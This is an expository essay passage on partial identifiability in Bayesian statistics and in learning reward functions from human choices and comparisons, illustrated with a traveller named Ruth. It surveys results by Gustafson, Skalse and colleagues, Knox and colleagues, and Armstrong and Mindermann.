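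A sufficiently dogmatic prior can make a learner certain of both values. In an example from Florens and Simoni, the data identify only the sum of two parameters, but the prior gives probability 1 to a single line in the plane. Suppose a machine's prior gives probability 1 to *a* exceeding *b* by exactly 1. Once it learns that the sum is 1, it becomes certain that the values are (1, 0). With the same data, a machine whose prior gives probability 1 to *b* exceeding *a* by 1 becomes certain of (0, 1). Each converges only because its prior gave zero probability to everything off its own line. Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification "completely artificial" in models with finitely many parameters. They find more natural cases in infinite-dimensional models, where the unknown is a setting of the process that generated the identified quantities, and an infinite record of those quantities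 can determine the setting exactly.

Bayesians have disagreed about how much unidentifiability matters. In 1971 Lindley remarked that it "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", which San Martín and González (2010) give as a prominent example of the controversy. Lindley's remark is true of the calculation: if the prior probabilities add up to 1, so do the posterior probabilities, and the learner always gets an answer. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, accepts this but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". The drawback is that some quantities, such as *a* − *b* for Ruth's machines, have exactly the same distribution before and after the data.

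Even the calculation can fail with an *improper* prior, one whose total probability is infinite. Suppose an engineer spreads probability evenly over the entire plane of possible values, hoping to assume nothing. In an ordinary problem, the data would soon turn this into a proper distribution. Here the data concentrate the probability around a line but leave it spread evenly along the line's infinite length, so the total is still infinite and cannot be rescaled to 1.

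### What an infinite amount of data leaves open

Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, holds that one should work out what unlimited data would teach before collecting any. If the unknowns can be split into φ and λ, where φ is an ordinary quantity that data can estimate, then the posterior for φ shrinks to a point and the posterior for λ tends to its prior distribution given the true φ, as derived above. According to Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, Poirier and Gustafson described this limit in a series of examples, and Moon and Schorfheide proved it in 2012. They showed that the total variation distance between the posterior and its predicted limit goes to zero, so for large samples the two give nearly the same probability to every proposition about the unknowns.

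Knowing φ often rules out some values of the quantity we care about, so we still learn something about it from the data. *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) considers a medical test with unknown error rates. Suppose doctors know that the test detects at least 80 per cent of cases and clears at least 80 per cent of healthy people, and that half of a very large population tests positive. If the test never misses a case but wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy people, 37.5 per cent of the population has the disease. If it never flags a healthy person but misses 20 per cent of cases, the figure is 62.5 per cent. Only these two figures and those between them are possible, and statisticians call this range the *identification region*.

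A doctor who began by thinking every figure from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely has made real progress, since anyone who accepts the limits on the test's errors must accept the range. But each doctor's opinions within the range depend on how probable that doctor considers the various error rates, and testing more people in the same way would give no information about which of those rates are more probable.

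Jiang extends the limit result to problems with no obvious split into φ and λ, and to *quasi-posteriors*, which replace the likelihood with a score for how badly each hypothesis fits the data. Economists use quasi-posteriors when they trust a statement about averages but don't have a full probability model. In the limit, hypotheses outside the identification region get no probability, so Savage's argument still applies to them. The prior determines how probability is distributed inside the region. In the simplest cases, the limit is just the prior cut off at the region's edges and rescaled. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* adds that probability disappears exponentially fast beyond any fixed distance outside the region, while the density inside stays above some positive constant, provided that the region has an interior.

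It can be hard to tell whether a problem has unidentified dimensions, because comparing the number of unknowns with the number of observed frequencies is not a reliable check. Gustafson's 2009 report describes a model with nine unknowns, in which people from three populations take two imperfect medical tests. The results provide nine independent frequencies, but other statisticians had proved that these do not determine the unknowns. The report offers a simulation method for harder cases. The method draws hypotheses from the prior, adjusts and weights them to match the distribution that infinite data would reveal, and measures how much they still vary. An engineer could do the same with a set of planned questions to find out which of a person's values the answers would leave to the prior.

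Gustafson found that the limiting distributions in the medical models he studied were narrower than one might expect, so data from an unidentified model can still be useful. But a distribution can be narrow either because the identification region is small or because the prior is concentrated within that region, and people with different priors would agree only in the first case.

A preference for simple hypotheses raises the same difficulty. It does no lasting harm where the data eventually settle a question, but Jiang and Li (2015), in *On Bayesian Oracle Properties*, warn against relying on it where they do not. In their example, a quantity's true value is 0.1, but the data show only that it lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the simple hypothesis that it is exactly 0 also fits. Suppose a learner gives this hypothesis a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly from −1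 to 1. The data rule out four fifths of the alternatives, and the probability of exactly 0 rises to 0.83. If the quantity is how much a traveller cares about some feature of a journey, the learner will become fairly confident that the traveller doesn't care about it, although the data fit the true value just as well. Jiang and Li advise averaging over all the models that fit instead of picking the most probable one, because averaging still gives the true value some weight.

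### Confident intervals inside an undecided region

A learner often reports a *credible interval*, a range that contains, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. In an identified problem with a well-behaved model, the interval shrinks towards the true value as data accumulate, and about 95 per cent of large data sets produce an interval that contains the true value. In a partially identified problem, the interval eventually stops shrinking, but it can still be much narrower than the region of values that the data cannot rule out.

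Jiang uses rounded data as a simple example, as do Moon and Schorfheide. Suppose Ruth rates her journeys out of ten, and the app drops everything after the decimal point. After a huge number of journeys, the average recorded rating is 6.0, so her real average could be anything from 6 up to 7. One learner believes that most of her ratings fall just above a whole number, so that rounding down removes little, and another believes that most fall just below. Their prior densities for *u*, the average amount removed, are 10(1 − *u*)⁹ and 10*u*⁹ respectively. Their 95 per cent intervals for Ruth's real average are 6.00 to 6.26 and 6.74 to 7.00. Although the learners have the same unlimited data, each is at least 95 per cent sure that the other's interval is wrong.

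Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that this pattern is general. In large samples, a Bayesian set of the most probable values leaves out parts of the estimated identification region. Frequentist confidence sets, designed to contain the truth in a given share of repeated samples whatever the truth is, extend a little beyond the region's edges. Even a learner with a flat prior would report an interval only 0.95 wide for Ruth's ratings, leaving out a twentieth of the values that fit.

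The 95 per cent also changes its meaning. Gustafson explains, in a study of credible intervals, that for any given truth the interval settles to a fixed range as the data grow, so in the limit it contains the truth in 100 per cent of data sets or in none. If Ruth's real average is 6.1, the first learner's interval nearly always contains it and the second learner's never does. If it is 6.5, both fail every time. The 95 per cent is now only an average over possible truths, weighted by the learner's own prior. The convergence theorems have a similar weakness, because "almost surely" allows failure at truths with a total prior probability of zero, but here the truths at which the interval fails have a total prior probability of 5 per cent.

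Gustafson proves that a surprise in the data would not warn the learner of a failure. Whatever value φ turns out to have, likely or unlikely, the learner's prior gives the same 5 per cent probability to the cases where the interval fails. Suppose that some patients in a clinical trial would never take the treatment and others would always take it, whatever group they were in. The trial cannot show the average outcome for the first kind of patient with treatment, or for the second kind without it. With uniform priors, the interval for the treatment's average effect fails in the limit only when these two unknown averages are extreme in opposite directions. Many of the failures involve an average effect near the middle of the prior, which nobody would find unusual.

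Some statisticians count the prior's lasting influence as an advantage. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, stress that the prior does not move the identified region's boundary and only affects which values inside are more probable, so researchers can add what they know from other sources without hiding where it came from. They also show how to construct a credible set for the region itself, which requires no prior on λ. The influence of the prior it does require fades as data accumulate.

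Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, measured how much the ranking inside the region helps. In the clinical trial, different values of φ can lead to the same region but to different distributions across it, so the data contain slightly more information than the region alone. The full limiting posterior typically gave the true effect 2.4 per cent more probability density than the best forecast based on the region alone, and about 0.3 per cent more in an example from genetics. Using the prior properly mattered more: the best forecast based on the region typically gave the true effect about 15 per cent more density than the original prior cut off at the region's edges. But as Gustafson acknowledges, these comparisons draw the true values from the same prior that the learner uses. They therefore show how much a good prior helps, and there is little reason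 to expect the same benefit for a machine with a prior that an engineer picked for convenience.

### Weakly identified dimensions

Many values do affect the feedback, but so slightly or so rarely that the prior keeps much of its influence on any realistic amount of data. The arithmetic is simple when the distributions are normal. A learner's estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the value that the data alone would suggest, and the prior's share is

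$$w = \frac{1/\tau^2}{1/\tau^2 + I}$$

Here τ² is the prior variance and *I* is the total *information* in the data about this dimension, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate based on the data alone. Information from independent observations adds up. If *I* grows without limit, the prior's influence shrinks to zero at the rate given by the formula.

For a choice under the Bradley–Terry rule, the information is x²p(1 − p), where x is how much the two options differ in the dimension and p is the probability of choosing one of them. It is greatest when the choice is evenly balanced, and for options one unit apart it is then 0.25. (For choices the formula for w is an approximation, but a good one here. After a single balanced choice, it moves a learner with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1 by 0.40, and the exact answer is 0.41.)

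Suppose the machine does offer Ruth two journeys that differ in whether the company passes on her travel records, but only in one comparison in a million. Each such comparison carries information of 0.25. With a prior variance of 1, the prior's share falls as follows.

| Comparisons in total | Comparisons that vary the records | Information | Prior's share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
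| 4 million | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 36 million | 36 | 9 | 10% |
| 396 million | 396 | 99 | 1% |

After a million comparisons, two machines whose estimates about her records started one unit apart are still 0.8 apart. By contrast, for the value of a train over a bus, which varies in almost every comparison, the prior's share of the estimate falls to 1 per cent after about 500 comparisons. If the comparisons come at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the million concerns her records, in which case the prior keeps its full weight.

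Small differences are as much of a problem as rare ones, because the information depends on the square of x. If every comparison varied the records question by a tenth of a unit, each would provide only 0.0025 units of information, and the prior's share would take about 40,000 comparisons to fall to 1 per cent. A more confident prior keeps its weight longer. With a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, it would still have 99.75 per cent of the weight after a million comparisons if only one of them was about her records.

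Weak identification often occurs close to a point where identification fails completely. Gustafson's 2009 report gives an example with two medical tests and two populations. If the disease is equally common in both populations, the results cannot separate the tests' error rates from the disease's frequency. If it is slightly more common in one, the results can separate them in principle, but the estimates are poor. The same is true of speed and quiet if a few of Ruth's trains are noisy. Her choices then contain some information about *a* − *b*, so it would count as identified under a theorem about infinite data. But a machine with a finite record may learn hardly more about it than if every train were quiet.

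### When the total information is finite

In these examples, the information keeps growing, and the prior would wash out if anyone could wait long enough. It need not keep growing. Suppose Ruth rates every journey on a continuous scale, with random variation of variance 1, and the machine already knows everything about her except λ, the value she places on quiet. The operator is gradually replacing its noisy vehicles, so her journeys differ less and less in how noisy they are. Say that quiet contributes λ/m to her mth rating. That rating then carries information of 1/m², and the total after n ratings is

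$$I = 1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

This never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many ratings she gives. With a prior variance of 1, the prior's share falls towards 1/2.64, or about 38 per cent, but never goes below it.

| Number of ratings | Prior's share if quiet always contributes λ | If it contributes λ/√m | If it contributes λ/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 25.5% | 39.2% |
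| 100 | 1.0% | 16.2% | 38.0% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 6.5% | 37.8% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 37.8% |

In the middle case, the prior washes out, but slowly. The information is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which has no upper limit but reaches only about 14 after a million ratings.

If the contribution shrinks as 1/m, λ affects every rating, and any two values of λ give the ratings different distributions. λ is identified in that sense, but the machine will never be able to determine its value. Someone who saw the entire infinite sequence of ratings and had to guess whether λ was 0 or 1 would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

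The total information about λ is finite, which prevents the data from identifying λ exactly and also guarantees that forecasts merge. For two possible values of λ, the mean ratings differ by (λ₁ − λ₂)/m, as in QuantEcon's stream of measurements with gaps of 2/m. The squares of these gaps add up to (λ₁ − λ₂)²*I*, where *I* is now the total information in the infinite record. Because *I* is finite, the two distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, by Kakutani's dichotomy. If *I* were infinite, they would be mutually singular, and an infinite record would determine λ exactly.

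Here, a learner with a normal prior comes to forecast all future ratings correctly, in the sense that its forecast merges strongly with the truth, but its uncertainty about λ never falls below a standard deviation of 0.61. The merging theorem applies because all possible values of λ give positive probability to the same events, so the learner gives positive probability to every event that the true value does. The opposite happened with the coin of fixed bias, where a learner with a smooth prior found the bias but never merged strongly with the coin.

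Suppose two machines start with prior means of 0 and 1 for λ, each with a variance of 1. After 100 ratings, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.31 to 0.015, but the distance between their opinions about λ has fallen only from 0.38 to 0.24, where it stays. Their forecasts agree because future ratings hardly depend on λ. If the operator brought back one of the old noisy vehicles, so that ratings depended fully on λ again, the machines' predictions of Ruth's next rating would differ by 0.38.

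## What choices and comparisons leave undetermined in a reward function

A more varied timetable would have let Ruth's machines separate speed from quiet. But when each decision affects the next, a learner may be unable to determine part of a reward function even if it observes every possible situation infinitely often and knows exactly how people turn rewards into choices.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several common kinds of feedback leave undetermined in a reward function. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which a person in state s takes an action a and moves, possibly at random, to a new state s′. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on all three. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal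 policy earns the highest expected total reward. The total weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1.

### Four ways to change a reward function

*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The person's reward rises by the discounted potential of each state they enter and falls by that state's full potential one step later. Over a long run these changes cancel, except for the subtracted potential of the first state. Every run from that state loses the same amount, so the differences in total discounted reward between runs don't change.

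*Redistribution over successor states* changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes but not their average. Suppose Ruth's train is on time 80 per cent of the time. The average reward is 1 whether every journey gets a reward of 1 or the reward is 2 when the train is on time and −3 when it is late.

*Positive rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A *zero-preserving monotone transformation* keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero, but it can stretch some gaps more than others. For example, it could turn rewards of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 2 and 300.

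The table shows which of these changes would not affect each kind of feedback, according to Skalse and colleagues' theorems. People may compare short stretches of behaviour or complete runs from a starting state.

| Feedback | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Rescaling | Monotone transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
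| Noiseless comparisons of stretches | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden in some problems |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | Partly hidden | Unresolved | Hidden | Hidden in some problems |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Partly hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |

"Partly hidden" means that shaping is undetectable if every starting state has the same potential. None of these sources contains information about the rewards of impossible transitions.

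Optimal behaviour is the least informative of the six sources for most purposes. It shows only which actions are best in each state, so it can't reveal changes to the reward function that leave the best actions the same, including many that fit none of the table's columns. Noisily rational people choose better actions more often, and the frequencies show how much better those actions are. A learner who knows how noisy the choices are can therefore recover the scale of the rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for one model of noisily rational choice to continuous states and actions.

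Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones. Someone who always picks the better option gives the same answer whether it leads by 1 or by 1,000. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the size of the lead can be calculated from how often a person picks the worse option. If a person prefers a single step to an empty stretch, which is worth 0, in 73 per cent of comparisons, the step has a reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on infinite data and on the exact form of the noise. When one option leads by 10, the rule predicts that a person will pick the worse one about once in 22,000 answers, so a realistic data set would provide little information about leads of that size.

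### Potential shaping with two states

Suppose Ruth is either at home or in town each day, and can either stay there or travel to the other place. Going to town has a reward of −1, staying there for a day has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. Her discount factor is 0.9. Staying in town for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so going there from home and staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Waiting a day first is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is 0.8 less. Once she is in town, going home and returning the next day is also worth 7.2, which is 2.8 less than staying.

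Now set the potential at home to 0 and try two different potentials for the town.

| What Ruth does | Original reward | Potential of 10 in town | Potential of −200 in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes from home to town | −1 | 8 | −181 |
| Stays in town | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Goes from town to home | 0 | −10 | 200 |

The second column of rewards seems to describe a woman who loves arriving in town, feels nothing while she is there and hates to leave. In the third, she dreads the journey out and is delighted to come home. But in all three columns, going to town is worth 0.8 more than waiting, and staying there is worth 2.8 more than leaving. Under the usual model of noisy choice, with the confidence parameter c set to 1, she therefore has a 69 per cent chance of going to town on any day at home and a 94 per cent chance of staying on any day in town, so nobody could work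 out which of the three reward functions she has from a record of her movements, however long.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

All three reward functions recommend going to town and staying there, so a machine that plans Ruth's days can use any of them. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all reward functions that fit the same noisily rational behaviour rank policies in the same order, as long as the machine acts in the same environment with the same discount factor. They call this ambiguity "unproblematic". The machine's actions therefore do not depend on how the prior divides probability among these reward functions.

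Optimal behaviour gives a weaker guarantee. It identifies the best policies but, except in the smallest problems, not how the others rank. Suppose Ruth always takes the train, which is worth 10 to her. The bus might be worth 9 and a taxi −100, or the other way round. The difference doesn't change her best choice while trains are running, but on a day without them the two reward functions lead to opposite choices. It also matters if the machine cannot find the best policy and has to settle for another.

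### When the environment changes

Redistributing reward between outcomes leaves choices unchanged only while the chances of those outcomes stay the same. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for every train, and another gives 2 for a punctual train and −3 for a late one. Both average 1 when 80 per cent of trains are punctual, but if that share falls to 50 per cent, the second averages −0.5. An agent with the first reward function would still choose the train over a bus worth 0, while an agent with the second would now choose the bus.

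A small change in probability can turn a positive expected reward negative. Rewards of 41 for a punctual train and −159 for a late one average 1 when 80 per cent of trains are punctual, and −1 when 79 per cent are. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any feedback that redistribution leaves unchanged. Whatever expected reward is chosen for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits all the old feedback and gives exactly those values in the new environment.

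Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, on which a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first encourages steps to the right and the second discourages them.

Potential shaping becomes harmful when the discount factor changes. Suppose the machine plans Ruth's days with a factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9. Under the original reward, going to town and staying there is worth about 7.1. Under the reward with a potential of −200, the same plan is worth about −11, so the machine keeps her at home. With a more negative potential, a smaller change in the discount factor would reverse the decision. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment, and for any change in the discount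 factor, some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank policies as differently as the paper's measure allows.

An engineer could avoid redistribution by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action. A reward for booking the train then can't depend on whether it arrives late. If Ruth cares about lateness, this restriction gives her true reward function zero probability. The restriction also doesn't rule out shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies rewards of this kind only up to a potential, "regardless of how rich the data is".

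Shaping of this kind can do harm in a new environment even if the discount factor stays the same. Suppose Ruth's reward of 8 for going to town is attached to setting out, whether or not she gets there, and a strike then stops all transport. Under the original reward, setting out has a reward of −1 and achieves nothing, so she should stay at home. Under the shaped reward, she gets 8 each time she sets out, so the machine sends her to the station every morning until the strike ends. If the reward could depend on where she ends up, a failed trip would start and finish at home, and shaping would leave its reward at −1.

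New options can also lead to states that nobody could reach before. The old feedback contains no information about the rewards there, so the learned values depend mostly on the learning method's assumptions.

### Preferences over summed rewards

Noisy comparisons of short stretches did best in the table, but asking people for them may not be enough to identify the best policy. Knox and colleagues found three situations in which the usual model, based on total reward, fails to identify it even from infinitely many comparisons of equally long stretches.

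Even noiseless comparisons of outcomes can leave open which action is best. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. Whether the prize is 11 or 9, a person who answers without error prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. But on average the risky action earns 0.5 with the larger prize and loses 0.5 with the smaller. The same problem can arise without chance. Suppose Ruth can get home by a taxi, with a reward of −3, or by two buses in a row. The buses are better if each has a reward of −1, and the taxi is better if each has a reward of −2. If she compares only single rides, she ranks either bus above the taxi in both cases.

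When a task can end at different times, comparisons between equally long stretches of behaviour may not determine the best behaviour, even if the answers are noisy. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals by the same amount, so the answers stay the same. But a reward of −1 per step makes it best to leave a maze as fast as possible, while a reward of +1 makes it best never to leave, and the comparisons can't distinguish the two. In Knox and colleagues' experiments with small grid worlds, the summed-reward model performed catastrophically until they added a workaround. Skalse and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it also allows comparisons between stretches of different lengths, including an empty stretch.

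In the last situation, the stretches being compared are one step long. The discount factor has no effect on a one-step total, so it can't be inferred from the answers. It still matters for longer choices. Someone who can have 1 now or 3 two steps later should wait if the factor is 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 2.43, but not if it is 0.5, which makes it worth 0.75. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on fine-tuning language models uses one-step stretches. An engineer can remove the ambiguity by supplying the right discount factor, but can't learn it from the comparisons.

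Knox and colleagues prove that answers based on how far decisions fall short of the best available ones, as in their model, always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, even without noise. This requires people to recognise good decisions, and the guarantee covers only the environment they were judging. Shaping and redistribution do not change how far an action falls short of the best one, so neither can be detected from the answers. If Ruth answered this way, we could not tell whether she minds late trains, but we could if she made noisy comparisons of summed rewards.

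### People who discount hyperbolically

So far a reward has lost the same fraction of its value with every step of delay. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. This can make them change their minds as a reward gets closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership, with k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home, which is worth 0.

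What people do depends on how they handle the conflict. A *resolute* person joins and exercises as planned. A *naïve* person joins, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they would go home, so they never join.

A second naïve person gets a reward of 1 from joining, dislikes exercise by 1 and gets no benefit from it. For both people, joining is worth 1 more than not joining, and exercising is worth 1 less than going home. So they behave identically, including how often they slip. A machine meant to help them might evaluate their options without the bias, using ordinary discounting with a factor of 0.9. For the first person, joining and exercising is then worth 8.9, so the machine should get them to exercise. The second person should join and go home.

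The machine may be unable to identify which person it is helping, even given that both are naïve and discount hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function has such a double in nearly any environment where each episode must end, whether the person is resolute, naïve or sophisticated. The exception is when the machine and the person discount the next step equally. They also show that, for naïve and sophisticated people, the reward functions that fit the behaviour are related by modified forms of potential shaping.

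### Is most of the ambiguity harmless in practice?

An engineer could accept these theorems and still think they matter little in practice. In a fixed environment, most common kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy. The harmful reward functions often look contrived, and data from a second environment can rule many of them out. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ in the right way, a learned reward will transfer even when the data don't fully identify it.

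The objection is right about fixed environments, but there a machine can simply copy what people do. As Villin and colleagues explain, learning a reward function is appealing because the function can, in principle, carry over to new conditions, whereas copied behaviour is tied to the old ones. The ambiguity is therefore most harmful when conditions change, which is also when a reward function would be most useful.

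A second environment helps only if it differs enough from the first. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two environments that together identify the reward up to a constant. If the demonstrators are only approximately optimal, the learned reward can still do very badly in a third environment. In that environment, the right state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the policy based on the learned reward earns about 4.81 less in total than the best policy. This is weak identification again, since small errors in the demonstrations can outweigh the little information that the second environment adds.

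Nobody believes Ruth loses 159 when her train is late, and a prior concentrated on modest rewards would give that possibility almost no weight. Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss this kind of defence. If the true reward function probably belongs to a restricted set, such as the simple ones, and the learner prefers members of that set, then a guarantee that holds within the set will probably hold for the learned reward too. But the feedback fits −159 as well as it fits 1, so the guarantee depends on correctly judging which rewards are likely. The harm can also occur with modest rewards. A traveller who gains 2 from a punctual train and loses 3 from a late one is at least as believable as one who doesn't care about delays, and a prior that favours modest rewards would rule out neither.

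## When the learner is also unsure how feedback reflects values

So far the machine may have been unsure what Ruth values, such as whether she prefers the train, but it has known how her values lead to her choices. Nobody knows that link exactly for a real person. People forget things, plan badly and misjudge risks, and many of these mistakes are systematic, so a machine that treats them as random slips can draw the wrong conclusions. An engineer might therefore want the machine to learn the feedback model from the data as well.

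Under the logistic rule, Ruth's choices depend only on the product cg, where g is the reward of the train minus the reward of the bus and c is the confidence parameter from the first section. If she takes the train 73 per cent of the time, the product is 1. She may prefer the train by 1 and have a c of 1, or prefer it by 2 and have a c of 0.5. She may also prefer the bus by 1 and have a c of −1, meaning she tends to choose the option she likes less. In that case, a helpful machine should book the bus. Engineers rule this out by assuming that c is positive, but Ruth's journeys provide no evidence for that assumption.

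### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general problem. They call the link between values and behaviour a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and errors. They assume that the machine already has the person's exact policy π, so further observation would add nothing. The machine's task is to split π into a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π. Any such pair is *compatible* with the behaviour.

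Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. This holds because any reward function R can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns π. In the notation used earlier for unidentified values, φ is the policy and λ is the choice between compatible pairs. The part of the prior that data cannot revise now covers every possible reward function.

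Observing people in more environments can reduce some of the ambiguity that remains under a known feedback model. It may not help here, because the policy in this theorem already includes what the person would do in every state, and a planner can account for all of it. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss for any policy and any reward function.

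### Why a simplicity prior does not help

Results of this kind, in which nothing can be learned without assumptions, usually no longer hold once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They describe three compatible pairs that are very simple but absurd as accounts of a person.

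| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and returns her actual behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, so any journey will do |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, including her mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

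A short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of the policy plus a few extra lines of code, so each is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

A fourth pair is more worrying. Suppose (p, R) is the pair that an informed friend of Ruth's would endorse. Define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

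$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour and needs only two extra minus signs, but a machine that adopted it would work against everything Ruth wants.

A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the intended pair is 100 bits longer than one of the absurd ones, the prior odds against it are about 10³⁰ to 1. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour doesn't change the odds. The intended and reversed pairs differ little in length. If the minus signs add ten bits, the prior favours the intended pair by about a thousand to one. But another programming language could make the reversed pair shorter, so an engineer who relied on this gap would be letting the choice of language determine whether the learner concludes that Ruth likes trains.

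The choice of language is also the theorem's main assumption. Someone could design a language that gives the intended pair a one-character program and every other pair a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, one that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

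They conjecture that the intended pair is complex and support this with examples, but they do not prove it. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. If the conjecture is false, the simplicity prior no longer favours the absurd pairs by a wide margin, but it still doesn't pick out the intended pair. The absurd pairs are already close to the minimum complexity, so the intended pair can be at most slightly simpler.

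Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains if the measure also counts running time. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone does not exclude the first absurd pair, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone does not exclude the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other strange pairs to meet this requirement, such as one that matches one absurd pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

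### Is ordinary psychology enough?

The machine lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody could derive these beliefs from observation alone. The rule that c is positive is one such assumption.

An obvious reply is that we already have these assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. When Ruth runs for the train, misses it and swears, nobody concludes that she wanted to miss it. If there were any doubt, she could tell the machine what she wanted.

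Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this. Their theorem applies to people as well as machines, so they conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Ruth's swearing and explanations are also behaviour, so they are part of the policy. Under the reversed pair, she hates the train and her planner makes her run for it, swear when she misses it and tell everyone she wanted to catch it. The machine can count her words as evidence against the reversed pair only if it already assumes that people usually report their wants truthfully.

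Looking inside the person's head runs into a similar difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't hold the two cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he does. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. If we could read the algorithm in her head, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would need to know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that requires further assumptions.

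Ordinary psychology is probably the best prior available, and a machine that used it would almost certainly reject the reversed pair. It is still a prior, because feedback can't correct it where it settles the choice between compatible pairs. It is also less uniform than the missed-train case suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values.

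Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions will be enough to determine the rest from the data. They mention a promising first attempt, a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes.

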